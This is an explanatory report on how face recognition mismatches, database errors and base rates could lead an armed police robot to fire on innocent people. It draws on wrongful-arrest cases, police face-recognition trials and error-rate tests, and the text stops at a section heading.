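# How errors in face recognition and data matching could make a police robot fire on civilians

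## What an armed police robot would have to decide, and what exists today

A police robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, processes that data and acts on the physical world. This "sense-think-act" definition, which Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari adopt in *Regulating Police Robots*, covers wheeled bomb-disposal robots, aerial drones, four-legged robot dogs and humanoids. Most of these machines carry cameras. Some also run software that recognises faces, reads licence plates or picks out objects that look like weapons, and a few are armed.

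If police connect recognition software to a robot's weapon, the robot can fire at an innocent person because a camera system mistakes him for someone else or a database attaches a stranger's record to him. No documented case has come to light, but the parts of such a machine exist, and most have already failed separately. Failures have occurred in face searches, gun detectors, licence-plate checks, and military systems that fired automatically.

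### From camera to shot

A robot that used force without help would have to get through seven steps.

1. Detect a person. The software may mark a shop dummy as a human being, or miss a child half hidden behind a car and in the line of fire.
2. Identify the person. Face-recognition software compares the camera image with stored photographs. It may return the name of a stranger who looks similar, or no name for somebody whose photograph is on file.
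3. Look up records and combine them, a practice known as data cross-mining. The warrant that comes back may belong to a namesake, or a court may have withdrawn it last week.
4. Judge whether the person threatens anyone now. A phone can pass for a pistol, and a pistol for a phone.
5. Obtain authorisation. An operator may approve a bad proposal because it arrives looking certain, or the radio link may drop before the answer comes.
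6. Fire. The shot may hit the person standing behind the target.
7. Stop. The target drops the knife or falls down, and the machine carries on.

A mistake early in this list can cause others later. A wrong name brings up a stranger's criminal record, and a record of armed robbery makes the dark object in a man's hand look more like a gun. The weapon may then work exactly as its makers intended and still fire on an unarmed man.

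A second look can also correct a mistake. Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018, and Isaacs and colleagues describe one call about a man waving a gun. The drone's operator saw on the live video that the man was holding a lighter and told the officers on their way that he was unarmed. The case favors police drones, but it depended on a person checking the report against the video and on the drone having no way to act on the report first.

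### Why most alarms can be false

A false positive is a report of a match, weapon or threat that is not there, and a false negative is a failure to report one that is. The system usually computes a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a set value, called the threshold. How far an alarm can be trusted depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among everyone examined.

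In an invented example, a robot watches 10,000 people enter a festival, and ten of them carry guns, a base rate of one in a thousand. Its detector raises an alarm for nine of the ten. It also raises false alarms for 1% of the 9,990 people without guns, which is about 100 people. About 100 of the roughly 109 alarms are therefore for unarmed people, even though the detector's error rates seem low.

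With a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are correct is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Here the share is roughly 8%. When *b* is tiny, false alarms far outnumber true ones even if *f* is small.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more guns. Suppose a stricter setting cuts false alarms to one in a thousand but catches only six of the ten guns. It would raise about 16 alarms, ten of them false, and four armed people would walk in unnoticed. Either setting might be acceptable if a guard responds to each alarm by looking in a bag. But a machine that shoots at every alarm would cause about 100 innocent casualties at the lower threshold and about ten at the higher one.

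### Identity is not threat

Even a correct face match gives no reason to fire, because policing standards tie lethal force to an imminent danger to life. Isaacs and colleagues note that American use-of-force policies often follow the constitutional requirement that force be "reasonable". Even San Francisco's 2022 proposal to let police robots kill, which the city dropped, covered only situations that endangered officers' lives and left no other option, according to Tweakers' *Politie San Francisco mag toch geen robots inzetten die mensen kunnen doden*.

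A wanted notice concerns what someone may have done in the past, so matching a face to one does not show that the person is dangerous now. *Thailand* (2026), from the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, records that police cameras with face-matching software flag wanted suspects in the city of Pattaya, and that in 2025 they led to the arrest of three people in a bank-account fraud network. Even if all three matches were correct, a robot that fired on a match would have shot three fraud suspects. Better face recognition would not fix this, because the designers would have given the robot the wrong rule. A man shooting into a crowd, by contrast, is a danger whether or not his photograph is in any database.

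Threat is harder to define for a robot than for an officer, because an officer may fire to save his own life, which a robot never needs to do. Isaacs and colleagues point out that police policies and training assume an officer at the scene who may fear for his safety, an assumption that doesn't hold when force is used remotely. Supporters of armed robots argue that an operator out of danger can wait in an ambiguous situation, bring in a negotiator or choose a weaker weapon. Opponents answer that operators find it easier to hurt people they see on a screen, and that several officers watching together may each feel less responsible. Isaacs and colleagues leave the question open and ask for more study.

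A robot firing on its own could justify the shot only by a danger to another person. It would have to work out from video who is attacking whom, which requires much more than spotting a weapon.

### Who pulls the trigger

Under remote control, a person watches the video, picks the target and fires. The software can mislead that person but cannot shoot. Under human approval, the machine proposes a target and a person accepts or refuses, which can prevent a mistaken shot only if the person really checks the proposal. Under fully automatic firing, the machine selects and shoots by rules people set beforehand, so it shoots at someone each time a false positive passes those rules.

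A robot can move autonomously without deciding when to fire. Isaacs and colleagues describe robots that an operator steers for one task and that patrol unsupervised for another. By February 2026, more than 1,000 American agencies, mostly police, had federal waivers to fly autonomous surveillance drones, according to Truthout's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones*. These drones are unarmed, and software does much of the flying while a person manages the video feed.

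Fully automatic enforcement already exists in one mild form. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, cameras in Bangkok detect motorists who ride on the pavement, read their plates, and trigger fines and summonses without manual review. Someone fined by mistake loses money and has to spend time contesting the fine.

### Robots in use and on show

The best-known police killing by robot involved almost no automation. In July 2016 a gunman, Micah Johnson, killed five police officers in Dallas and then held out in a college building. After hours of negotiation, officers considered using a heavy rifle but rejected it because the walls were thin and the building was occupied. They fixed about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it to a wall near him and set off the charge. People had also found the gunman and judged the danger. Har and Lauer (2022), in *San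 Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*, describe Dallas police as the first to kill a suspect with a robot. The New Republic's *Are we entering the era of killer police robots?* reports that the police chief called it a last resort. The article also warns that killing at a distance makes it easier to misread an unclear scene or hurt a bystander.

Thailand's AI Police Cyborg 1.0, by contrast, has recognition software but no reported weapon. Thai police introduced it during the New Year festivities of April 2025. It combines footage from its own 360-degree cameras, street cameras and drones, searches for faces on a blacklist, and alerts officers, who make the arrests. By May 2025 it had reportedly helped police capture 14 fugitives.

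Officials also claim that the robot's software can tell water guns from real weapons, which matters at a festival where much of the crowd carries water guns and hardly anyone has a real weapon. Gizmodo's *Thailand Rings in New Year With Drone and CCTV-Powered Robot Cop* repeats the claim without test figures and adds that nobody seems to have seen the robot move. British police have planned a more modest trial. Biometric Update's *UK police force to test robot dog equipped with AI analytics* describes a Nottinghamshire robot dog with a camera meant to detect handguns, knives and hammers. An operator steers the dog from up to a kilometre away.

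China's RT-G, a spherical robot from Logon Technology, comes closer to combining face recognition with weapons. It navigates autonomously and carries less-lethal weapons, which are intended to stop a person without killing. It can reportedly chase a suspect over land and water and catch him in a net. The evidence is thin, as OECD's *China Deploys AI-Powered Spherical Crime-Fighting Robot* is an AI-generated summary and does not specify whether a person has to approve using the net. It mentions no reported abuse but lists misidentification among the possible harms.

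The division of labour is clearer for a robot dog that the firm NEXWISE showed at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. The dog locks onto a designated target and fires a restraining net from five to ten metres. In real operations, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms showcase robots’ potential in aviation, security and military applications* (2026), the dog identifies the person, somebody controls the launcher remotely, and staff on the spot do the rest. This is close to a human approving a machine's proposal, but a state newspaper repeating company material is weak evidence of what happens in the field.

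The uniformed humanoids at the same show were less formidable than they looked. Fuxi, from the state arms maker NORINCO, identifies people and raises alerts on sentry duty, and a human operator can control its movements remotely, according to Global Times' *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot, enabling remote human control* (2026). Leo-2, in a blue uniform and something like a police cap, gave hand signals from a four-wheeled cart. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *순찰돌고 짐 정리하고 그림 맞추고* (2026) reports that its makers offer it for patrols and for guiding visitors, and mentions no weapon.

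American police and their suppliers have moved unevenly toward armed machines. Axon, which makes the Taser electric-shock weapon, announced Taser drones in 2022 and then paused the work. Ghost Robotics has demonstrated a robot with a firearm. *San Diego approved to deploy new TAC-CAT* (Garrick) reports that the city has approved an armoured vehicle that an officer can drive remotely and that can release gas. *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* (Gault, July 2026) reports on a New Orleans police policy that would permit armed drones.

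### Drones against school shooters

Campus Guardian Angel, a company in Austin, Texas, has gone furthest in deploying drones that can use force around civilians. Deltona High School in Florida began using its system in autumn 2026. When staff press a panic button, pilots in Austin launch the nearest drones and steer them using onboard cameras, school cameras and digital maps. The drones carry sirens and strobe lights and can ram a person at up to 60 miles per hour, according to Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026). They also carry a pepper irritant, but accounts of it differ. Blad's *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (2026) describes drones that shoot pepper balls, while Dawn's *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026) describes pepper gel and no projectiles. The company says that artificial intelligence does not fly the drones.

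The company argues that its drones can stop an attacker faster than police. It aims to launch them within five seconds, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate him within 60. Police typically need minutes, and at Uvalde, Texas, in 2022 they took 77. Co-founder Justin Marston compares the drones to sprinklers, which schools have in addition to fire drills and extinguishers. Operators can also use the drone's radio to talk to a child who has a gun but has not fired it.

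Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that the idea rests on false assumptions about how shootings unfold. Gunmen move fast, and several teachers may press their buttons at once from different rooms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, expects accidental injuries to bystanders and people trying to help, and asks what happens if a gunman shoots at a drone while pupils are fleeing behind it. It also fears that school drones will make armed police drones seem normal. Marston concedes that nobody has used the system in a real shooting, that the drones cannot break through doors and that a gunman could shoot them down.

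The company is right that delay kills, but in those 15 seconds a pilot must also tell the attacker from a plain-clothes officer or a pupil who has picked up a dropped gun. The demonstrations that Police1, Dawn and EFF describe used dummies as attackers, so they tested flying and aiming but not whether a pilot could pick the right person out of a crowd. Marston has said that the company will ask local police for permission to use force but will not wait for it in an emergency, so the decision would then rest with a private pilot watching a video feed.

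### Has a police robot ever fired on its own decision?

Two short news searches in late 2026 found no case of a police robot that selected a person and fired without a human decision. One search returned the Dallas case, in which a person set off the charge. The searches could have missed an incident that a police force kept quiet or that only local papers covered.

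## The wrong name from a face search: Robert Dillon and Angela Lipps

American police have repeatedly arrested people after face-recognition software returned the wrong name. Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, is one of them. In August 2024 a sheriff's deputy arrested him at home on a charge of trying to lure a child out of a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. Dillon says he had never been to the town. Prosecutors dropped the charge about two months later.

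Most of the detail comes from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation that represents Dillon in his suit against the city, the Jacksonville sheriff and two officers. A complaint gives only the plaintiff's side. Some parts of this one quote police notes and warrant papers, which a court can check. Dillon's lawyers plead other parts "upon information and belief", which means the plaintiff thinks they are true but cannot yet prove them.

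### A photograph of a screen

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a Jacksonville Beach McDonald's repeatedly asked a girl under twelve whether she wanted to leave with him. The next morning an officer viewed the surveillance footage and attached two pictures taken with his phone to his report. Dillon's lawyers believe the officer photographed the computer screen instead of exporting the video file. That would have added glare, distorted the colours and reduced the resolution, when the man's face was already partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

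Scott O'Connell, the lead investigator, searched local booking photographs and the sex-offender register without finding a suspect, so he sent the pictures to neighbouring agencies. On 15 December James Walters, a sergeant in the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, replied by email. According to O'Connell's notes, Walters had run the photos through a face-recognition program, which found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. Dillon's lawyers believe the email left out the number of other candidates, their scores and any warning that the pictures were poor.

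It is unclear which program Walters used. The original June complaint, ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), named the Face Analysis Comparison and Examination System (FACES), which the Pinellas County sheriff runs for police across Florida. In the July version, the lawyers allege only that Walters searched a face-recognition database, and they no longer sue the Pinellas sheriff. Jacksonville police have access to FACES, so it is a fair example of what such a search involves. It holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving-licence photographs, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, so anyone with a Florida driving licence can turn up in a search for a criminal.

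### From a face to a ranked list

A face search starts from a probe image, the picture of the unknown person. The software detects the face, then locates landmarks such as the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It rotates and scales the picture until these points sit in standard positions, a step called alignment. A shadow across one eye can make the software misplace a landmark, so that every later step works from a distorted face.

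A neural network next turns the aligned face into a list of numbers, often 512, called a template. No single number stands for anything as simple as the width of the nose. Engineers train the network on a huge set of photographs labelled by person until photographs of the same person give similar lists and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. A small or blurred face gives the network little detail to use. The ACLU cites guidance from an American forensic standards body that current systems work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes, and may need more in bad conditions.

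The software then compares the probe's template with every template in the gallery, the collection of stored face images. A common measure is cosine similarity:

*s*(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Here **a** and **b** are the two templates. The software computes **a** · **b** by multiplying each number in one list by its counterpart in the other and adding up the results. It then divides by |**a**| and |**b**|, the lengths of the two vectors, so that the score depends only on their directions. The score is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The software sorts the gallery by this score and returns the highest-scoring photographs.

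A face search that ranks people by similarity puts someone first even when the man in the video isn't in the gallery. Suppose the gallery holds three other people, who score 0.41, 0.30 and 0.12. The person with 0.41 heads the list. If the software returns the top ten or top hundred candidates whatever their scores, an investigator sees a full list whether or not the culprit is in it. Software that drops candidates below a threshold score can return an empty list, but police then have to decide how high to set the threshold.

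The right person may also be far down the list of candidates, so examiners look past the top result. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, an innocent man, in January 2020. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a state police examiner in his case picked the ninth of 243 candidates.

### What 93 percent measures

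The "93%" in O'Connell's notes is a similarity score, not a probability. It measures how close two templates are, on a scale that the supplier chose. One supplier may use a percentage and another a number up to 1,000, and different programs can give the same two photographs quite different scores. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) treated the score as a probability, reporting that the software had concluded "with 93 percent confidence" that Dillon was the suspect.

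An investigator can't work out the probability that the match is correct from the score alone. He would also have to know how often two photographs of the same person score 93 or more, how often photographs of two different people do, how likely the culprit is to be in the gallery, and how many other people are in it. The festival gun detector has the same base-rate problem, with unarmed visitors in place of the other faces in the gallery.

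### Forty million faces

Let *f* be the false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. One comparison with a stranger avoids a false match with probability 1 − *f*. If the gallery holds *N* photographs of strangers, and each comparison is independent of the others, all of them avoid one with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

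1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

and the expected number of false matches is *N* × *f*.

If the false match rate were one in a million (an illustrative figure, not a measured rate for FACES), searching a gallery of 500 photographs would produce a false match about once in 2,000 searches. The chance of at least one false match per search would rise to 2.4% with 24,000 photographs and 63% with a million. With 40 million, roughly the size of FACES, about 40 photographs of strangers would score above the threshold in an average search, and almost every search would produce at least one.

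Suppose there is a 50% chance that the culprit's photograph is among the 40 million, and a 90% chance that it passes the threshold if it is. The results then contain on average 0.45 culprits and 40 strangers. Someone picked from them at random has about a 1% chance of being the man in the video, however high the percentage printed beside his name. The top-ranked person is more likely to be the culprit than a random one, because the right person usually scores higher than strangers. How much more likely depends on the software and the picture, and an officer can't work it out from the score alone.

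Real searches break the formula's assumptions. Most false matches are to people of the same sex and ethnic background as the person in the probe. Argueta and colleagues note that doubling the number of men in a gallery makes searches for men less accurate but barely affects searches for women. False matches also come in clusters, because a blurred probe may resemble hundreds of faces while a sharp one resembles none. Galleries also hold several photographs of some people, which tend to match or fail together. Clustering can lower the chance that a search returns any strangers, but the expected number of false matches remains *N* × *f* as long as *f* is the true average.

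A stricter threshold reduces *f* but misses more culprits, and a larger gallery requires a lower *f*. To expect one false match in a hundred searches of 40 million photographs, police would need a false match rate of one in four billion.

Argueta and colleagues cite tests on galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people in which the accuracy of the top result fell by about the same amount each time the gallery doubled in size. Other researchers found that this happens because the best-scoring strangers score higher as the gallery grows, while the right person's score hardly changes.

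A police robot would probably search a watchlist, a short gallery of wanted people. A short list makes a false match less likely in each search, but the robot would search it again for every passer-by. If it checked 10,000 festival visitors against 4,000 wanted people, it would make the same 40 million comparisons. At one false match in a million, it would again produce about 40 false matches, this time spread over the day, and each would be with a person standing in front of the robot.

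### The look-alike in the line-up

O'Connell looked for a second piece of evidence. On 10 January 2024 another officer showed the restaurant's manager six photographs, including one of Dillon. She had been busy on the night of the incident and had not heard everything the man said to the girl, but she knew him as a "regular customer". She picked Dillon's photograph and wrote that she was 100% sure. No officer showed the girl any photographs.

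The manager's choice seemed to confirm the software's, and O'Connell presented it that way in his warrant application. Dillon's lawyers argue that it repeated the software's error. The search had picked Dillon because he looked like the man in the video. Police then add "fillers" to the line-up, photographs of people known to be innocent, chosen because they look like the suspect. Dillon was therefore likely to look more like the man the manager remembered than anyone else in the line-up, and a witness with a good memory of the culprit could pick him for that reason.

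Argueta and colleagues tested this effect in a study published in July 2026. They used real booking photographs of adult African-American men, the largest group in their dataset, to build galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images. For each of eight "culprits", they removed all photographs of him from the galleries and then searched each gallery with a standard face-recognition model, so the top result was always an innocent stranger. They put this look-alike in a line-up with five fillers, using the same fillers for all three galleries so that only the look-alike changed.

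The witnesses were 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. Each studied a photograph of the culprit and sorted eight more pictures by whether they showed him, which took up to five minutes. After a one-minute break, they saw six line-up photographs one at a time and said whether each one showed the culprit. They did this for six culprits.

| Source of the look-alike | Students who picked the look-alike | Students who picked a filler | Students who correctly picked nobody |
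|---|---|---|---|
| Gallery of 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Gallery of 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Gallery of about 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

With the smallest gallery, students picked the look-alike about as often as the average filler (8.2% against 6.4%, dividing the filler choices by five). With the largest, they picked him more than twice as often as the average filler (20.2% against 8.5%). The software's similarity scores also rose with gallery size. The average cosine similarity between culprit and look-alike was 0.18 in the smallest gallery and 0.41 in the largest.

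Argueta and colleagues also report that larger galleries made witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. Students who picked someone rated their confidence on a ten-point scale, averaging 5.8 with the smallest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 6.2 with the largest. The difference between the largest and smallest galleries could be due to chance. The averages also include students who picked a filler, so they don't measure confidence in the look-alike alone.

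The experiment differs from police work in ways that could make mistakes either more or less likely in real cases. It used only eight culprits, and its witnesses were students who had studied a clear photograph minutes earlier. The manager in Jacksonville Beach made her choice more than two months after the event, but she knew the man from several visits. The researchers chose fillers who looked like the culprit. If police choose fillers who look like the suspect, as Dillon's lawyers describe, the look-alike should stand out more. FACES is also more than a thousand times larger than the biggest gallery in the test. The study doesn't give an error rate for real line-ups, but it makes it hard to treat a witness's choice as independent proof when a face search has picked the suspect.

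Indiana now forbids police from holding a line-up based on a face search alone. Under a settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face-search lead and a line-up.

### What O'Connell left out of the warrant application

O'Connell had evidence against the match from the first day. He called Dillon on the afternoon he received the email, and Dillon said that he lived in Fort Myers, had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to Dillon, O'Connell replied that he was looking at the mugshot and the video and was convinced the man was Dillon.

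On 9 January O'Connell asked for licence-plate camera records for Dillon's two vehicles from 1 to 3 November. An analyst found no sighting of either in Duval County, which includes Jacksonville Beach. By itself this is modest evidence that Dillon wasn't there, since cameras don't cover every road and he could have travelled in someone else's car. It is stronger when combined with the manager's statement that the culprit was a regular customer, because a regular customer is unlikely to drive 300 miles to a McDonald's.

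The warrant application of 31 July 2024 included the 93% match and the manager's choice. It omitted the plate search, the telephone call, the word "regular" and the distance to Dillon's home, according to the ACLU. A judge signed the warrant the next day, and Dillon was arrested on 26 August. He spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the case on 24 October, after he sent them text messages indicating he had spent the day of the offence at work, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

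The warrant may be more dangerous than the original search if a robot acts on it. Dillon was wanted from 1 August, so a patrol robot in Fort Myers with a clear view of him could have recognised him correctly and found a valid warrant for a crime against a child. Better cameras and software would have made that result more certain. The mistake was now in the records, and someone would have had to check the reasons for the warrant to find it. Police had eight months between the match and the arrest to do that, but a robot deciding whether to use force might have only seconds.

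### Angela Lipps

No witness misidentified Angela Lipps, of Elizabethton, Tennessee, but she lost far more time than Dillon did. US marshals arrested her in July 2025 on a warrant that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained over thefts from banks roughly 1,200 miles from her home. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that she spent six months in jail, and that the match came from Clearview AI, whose gallery consists largely of photographs gathered from the internet. Police in neighbouring West Fargo held the licence for the software and say they have received "numerous requests" from the Fargo force to use it.

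Lipps is suing the city and a detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million in damages. She alleges that she had never been to North Dakota, that she did not look like the woman on the surveillance video, and that no bank witness identified her. She also alleges that Heck sought the warrant without any evidence to back up the search result, and that she lost her home, car and belongings while she was in jail.

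In the Florida case, a line-up wrongly seemed to confirm the face match, and an officer held back evidence against it. In the North Dakota case, if Lipps's account is right, the match alone led to her arrest. Police there had rules against relying only on a face search, which Lipps cites in her suit.

### Leads, matches and known arrests

The Pinellas sheriff's office blames the police who used the result for Dillon's arrest. In a statement to Good Morning America, it said "Facial recognition results are never 'matches'" and called the claim that it had failed to train officers "patently false". Its training materials describe FACES as an investigative tool only. The office called the arrest "a people problem", according to Biometric Update, and said liability rests solely with any officer who treats a result as grounds for arrest.

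The sheriff's office is right that a search finds similar faces, and a detective who checks the person it finds can clear an innocent man with a few telephone calls. But a warning in the training materials is a weak safeguard if the detective receives a single name with "93%" beside it. Jacksonville Beach police had a written rule that officers must determine identity themselves. Dillon's lawyers point out that the rule did not explain how, so an officer could easily believe that a line-up satisfied it. The risk is even greater with a machine, because a robot that fires on a search result treats a lead as a match before anyone has investigated it.

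No one knows how often this happens. In April 2026 Yu and Wessler, both of the ACLU, listed 14 people in the United States whom police are publicly known to have wrongfully arrested after a false face-search result, including Dillon and Lipps. At least seven of the cases involved a tainted line-up. By June the count was 15, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), and reporters have since found another case in Jacksonville. The count is small compared with the number of searches, which is more than 8,000 a month on FACES alone, according to the original Dillon complaint. But it can't be turned into an error rate, because it includes only people who learned that a face search led to their arrest and whose cases became public.

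Several of the people on the list differed from the culprit in ways that a face template does not record. Michael Oliver had tattoos covering both arms. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the suspect and 70 pounds heavier, and Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant. An officer comparing the whole person with the video or the victim's description could have noticed these differences. A robot that passed only the face to its software would have no other evidence to check the match score against.

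Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the suspect to a mailing list of police and private investigators, and someone on it ran a face search and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from face-recognition software, but told police in two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the earlier case. If a computer had combined the three counties' files, they would have shown Williams under suspicion in all three, with no sign in two of them that the suspicion began with a face search.

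## Setting the threshold: police face recognition in Britain and Western Australia

The searches that led police to Dillon and Lipps were attempts to identify a suspect after a crime. Police also use live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist using cameras on vans and in streets. A patrol robot would probably do the same. Two forces of very different size, London's and Western Australia's, have published figures on how often the alerts are wrong.

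### Nine wrong alerts in Western Australia

Between 22 June and 31 October 2026, police in Western Australia scanned the faces of passers-by in 100 deployments at 43 locations, using cameras on or near marked vehicles. The watchlist held around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the police force's page on the trial, lists final totals of 1,380,882 faces, 292 alerts and nine incorrect alerts.

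The force puts its error rate at 0.00065%, which is nine errors divided by the number of faces. Dividing by the number of alerts gives 3.1%. The gap was similar after three months, when Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reported 905,117 faces, 209 alerts and eight errors. Those errors were 0.0009% of faces and 3.8% of alerts.

Both percentages are correct. The first is the chance that a scan will wrongly flag a passer-by who is not on the list, about one in 150,000. The second is the share of alerts that were wrong, about one in 32. An officer looking at an alert needs the second figure, as does anyone designing a robot that acts on each alert. If such a robot had fired at every alert, it would have shot nine people it had mistaken for someone else.

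A robot that fired on every alert would also have shot 283 people whom it had recognised correctly. The trial led to 122 arrests, so police arrested fewer than half of them. Officers also identified and spoke to 146 registered sex offenders and located ten people to check on their welfare. The watchlist includes missing persons and people who may harm themselves, so the robot could have attacked someone police were trying to help.

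None of the nine wrong alerts led to an arrest. Commissioner Col Blanch said each ended in a conversation, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). Under the force's rules, an alert alone is not grounds for arrest, and officers check the two images, the score and the conditions before they approach anyone.

Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia rejects the 0.00065% figure and wants to measure errors against arrests that end in conviction. If courts convicted only half of the 122, he argues, the error rate would be 50%. His measure confuses identity with guilt, since a court may acquit someone whom the cameras recognised correctly. But he is right to question the denominator. The published rate looks tiny because it counts more than a million people who walked past without incident, and an officer can learn almost nothing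 from it about the person the system has just flagged.

### When wanted people are rarer

As with the festival gun detector, a larger share of alerts is false when the people sought are rarer. In the trial, about one scan in 4,900 produced a correct alert. The table shows what would happen if the same equipment, with the same threshold and watchlist, scanned the same number of faces in places where people on the list appeared less often.

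| Scans that give a correct alert | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts as a share of faces | False alerts as a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4,900 (the trial) | 283 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3% |
| 1 in 49,000 | about 28 | 9 | 0.00065% | 24% |
| 1 in 490,000 | about 3 | 9 | 0.00065% | 76% |
| 1 in 4.9 million | about 0.3 | 9 | 0.00065% | 97% |

The error rate per face never changes, yet in the bottom row nearly every alert is false.

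Something similar to the second row may already have happened on a small scale. At the Perth Royal Show, police scanned 223,749 faces and got 15 alerts, or one per 15,000 faces, compared with one per 4,700 across the whole trial. If false alerts came at the trial's average rate, one or two of the 15 were wrong, or about 10%.

A robot looking only for armed and dangerous fugitives would be further down the table, because very few passers-by are armed and dangerous fugitives. Cutting the watchlist to a tenth of its length would reduce false alerts to roughly a tenth, but correct alerts would fall too. The share of alerts that are false would fall only if the fugitives left on the list appeared in public more often than the people removed from it, and fugitives have good reason to avoid being seen.

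Still, the trial's false match rate was very low. Checking 1.38 million faces against 4,000 people takes about 5.5 billion comparisons, so nine errors is roughly one in 600 million. The earlier example of a robot checking 10,000 festival visitors assumed a rate of one in a million and produced 40 false matches. At the Australian rate, the robot would produce about one false match every 15 festivals.

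### Buying fewer false matches with more misses

The trial does not measure missed matches, so nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past the cameras without an alert. To find out, police would have to put volunteers on the list and send them past the cameras at known times. The force calls its threshold "conservative", which keeps false alerts down but lets more wanted people through.

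Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which tests measuring equipment, has measured both errors for a different system. Police use this software, from the German firm Cognitec, to search the more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database after a crime. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office commissioned, used photographs of 401 volunteers. Most of the volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras, and some were police cadets under 18. The gallery held about 180,000 images, nearly all of them custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men.

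The researchers ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph was not. With no threshold, the right person ranked first in all but three of the 3,513. But a search without a threshold also returns strangers when the person is not in the gallery, so the researchers then set one. The next table shows the errors at five settings. Its last column gives the false positive identification rate, which is the number of searches that returned a match per 1,000 searches for people not in the gallery.

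| Threshold | People in the gallery whom the software missed, per 1,000 searches | Absent people for whom it returned a stranger, per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds many more of the right people and returns few additional strangers. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70, however, finds the right person in less than one more search per hundred and returns a stranger in about 30 more. These thresholds apply only to this software.

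False matches could still occur at 0.90, despite the zero in the top row. Even if all 3,914 searches were independent, a true rate of about one in 1,300 could produce no false matches. The searches were not independent, because the same 401 people appear repeatedly, so the true rate could be even higher.

The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test gallery. If false matches grow in proportion to gallery size, the false match rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise from two searches in 1,000 to roughly one in five.

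### Unequal error rates

The averages hide large differences between groups. NPL compared the groups' false positives at a threshold of 0.80, where there were enough to analyse, and their successful searches at 0.90.

| Group | False positive identification rate at 0.80 | Right person found at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
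| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |

The false positive rate was 5.5% for Black volunteers overall, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 0.04% for White volunteers. Chance could explain the difference between the Black and Asian rates, but not why both were higher than the White rate. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

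A likely cause is the set of training photographs. If few of them show Black women, the network is trained less to separate the templates of different Black women, so images of two different women get a higher similarity score. Using one threshold for everybody then produces more false matches among Black women.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives for every group in the test but made the misses unequal. The software then failed to return 13% of Black volunteers, 9% of White volunteers and 2% of Asian volunteers.

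Who gets wrongly matched also depends on whom police search for. NPL calculated the effect at a threshold of 0.70 if searches followed the ethnic and sex balance of arrests in England and Wales. Asian men made up 7% of those arrests but would be 27% of the people wrongly returned at the top of the results, while white men made up 69% of arrests and would be 29%. The actual shares would differ because the test gallery held equal numbers of each group, unlike a real custody database.

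NPL's earlier test of live face recognition software from NEC, which also supplied the Australian trial, showed a similar pattern. Computer Weekly reports that when the threshold dropped to 0.58 and 0.56, false positives rose and began to affect Black people disproportionately.

### Who chooses the setting

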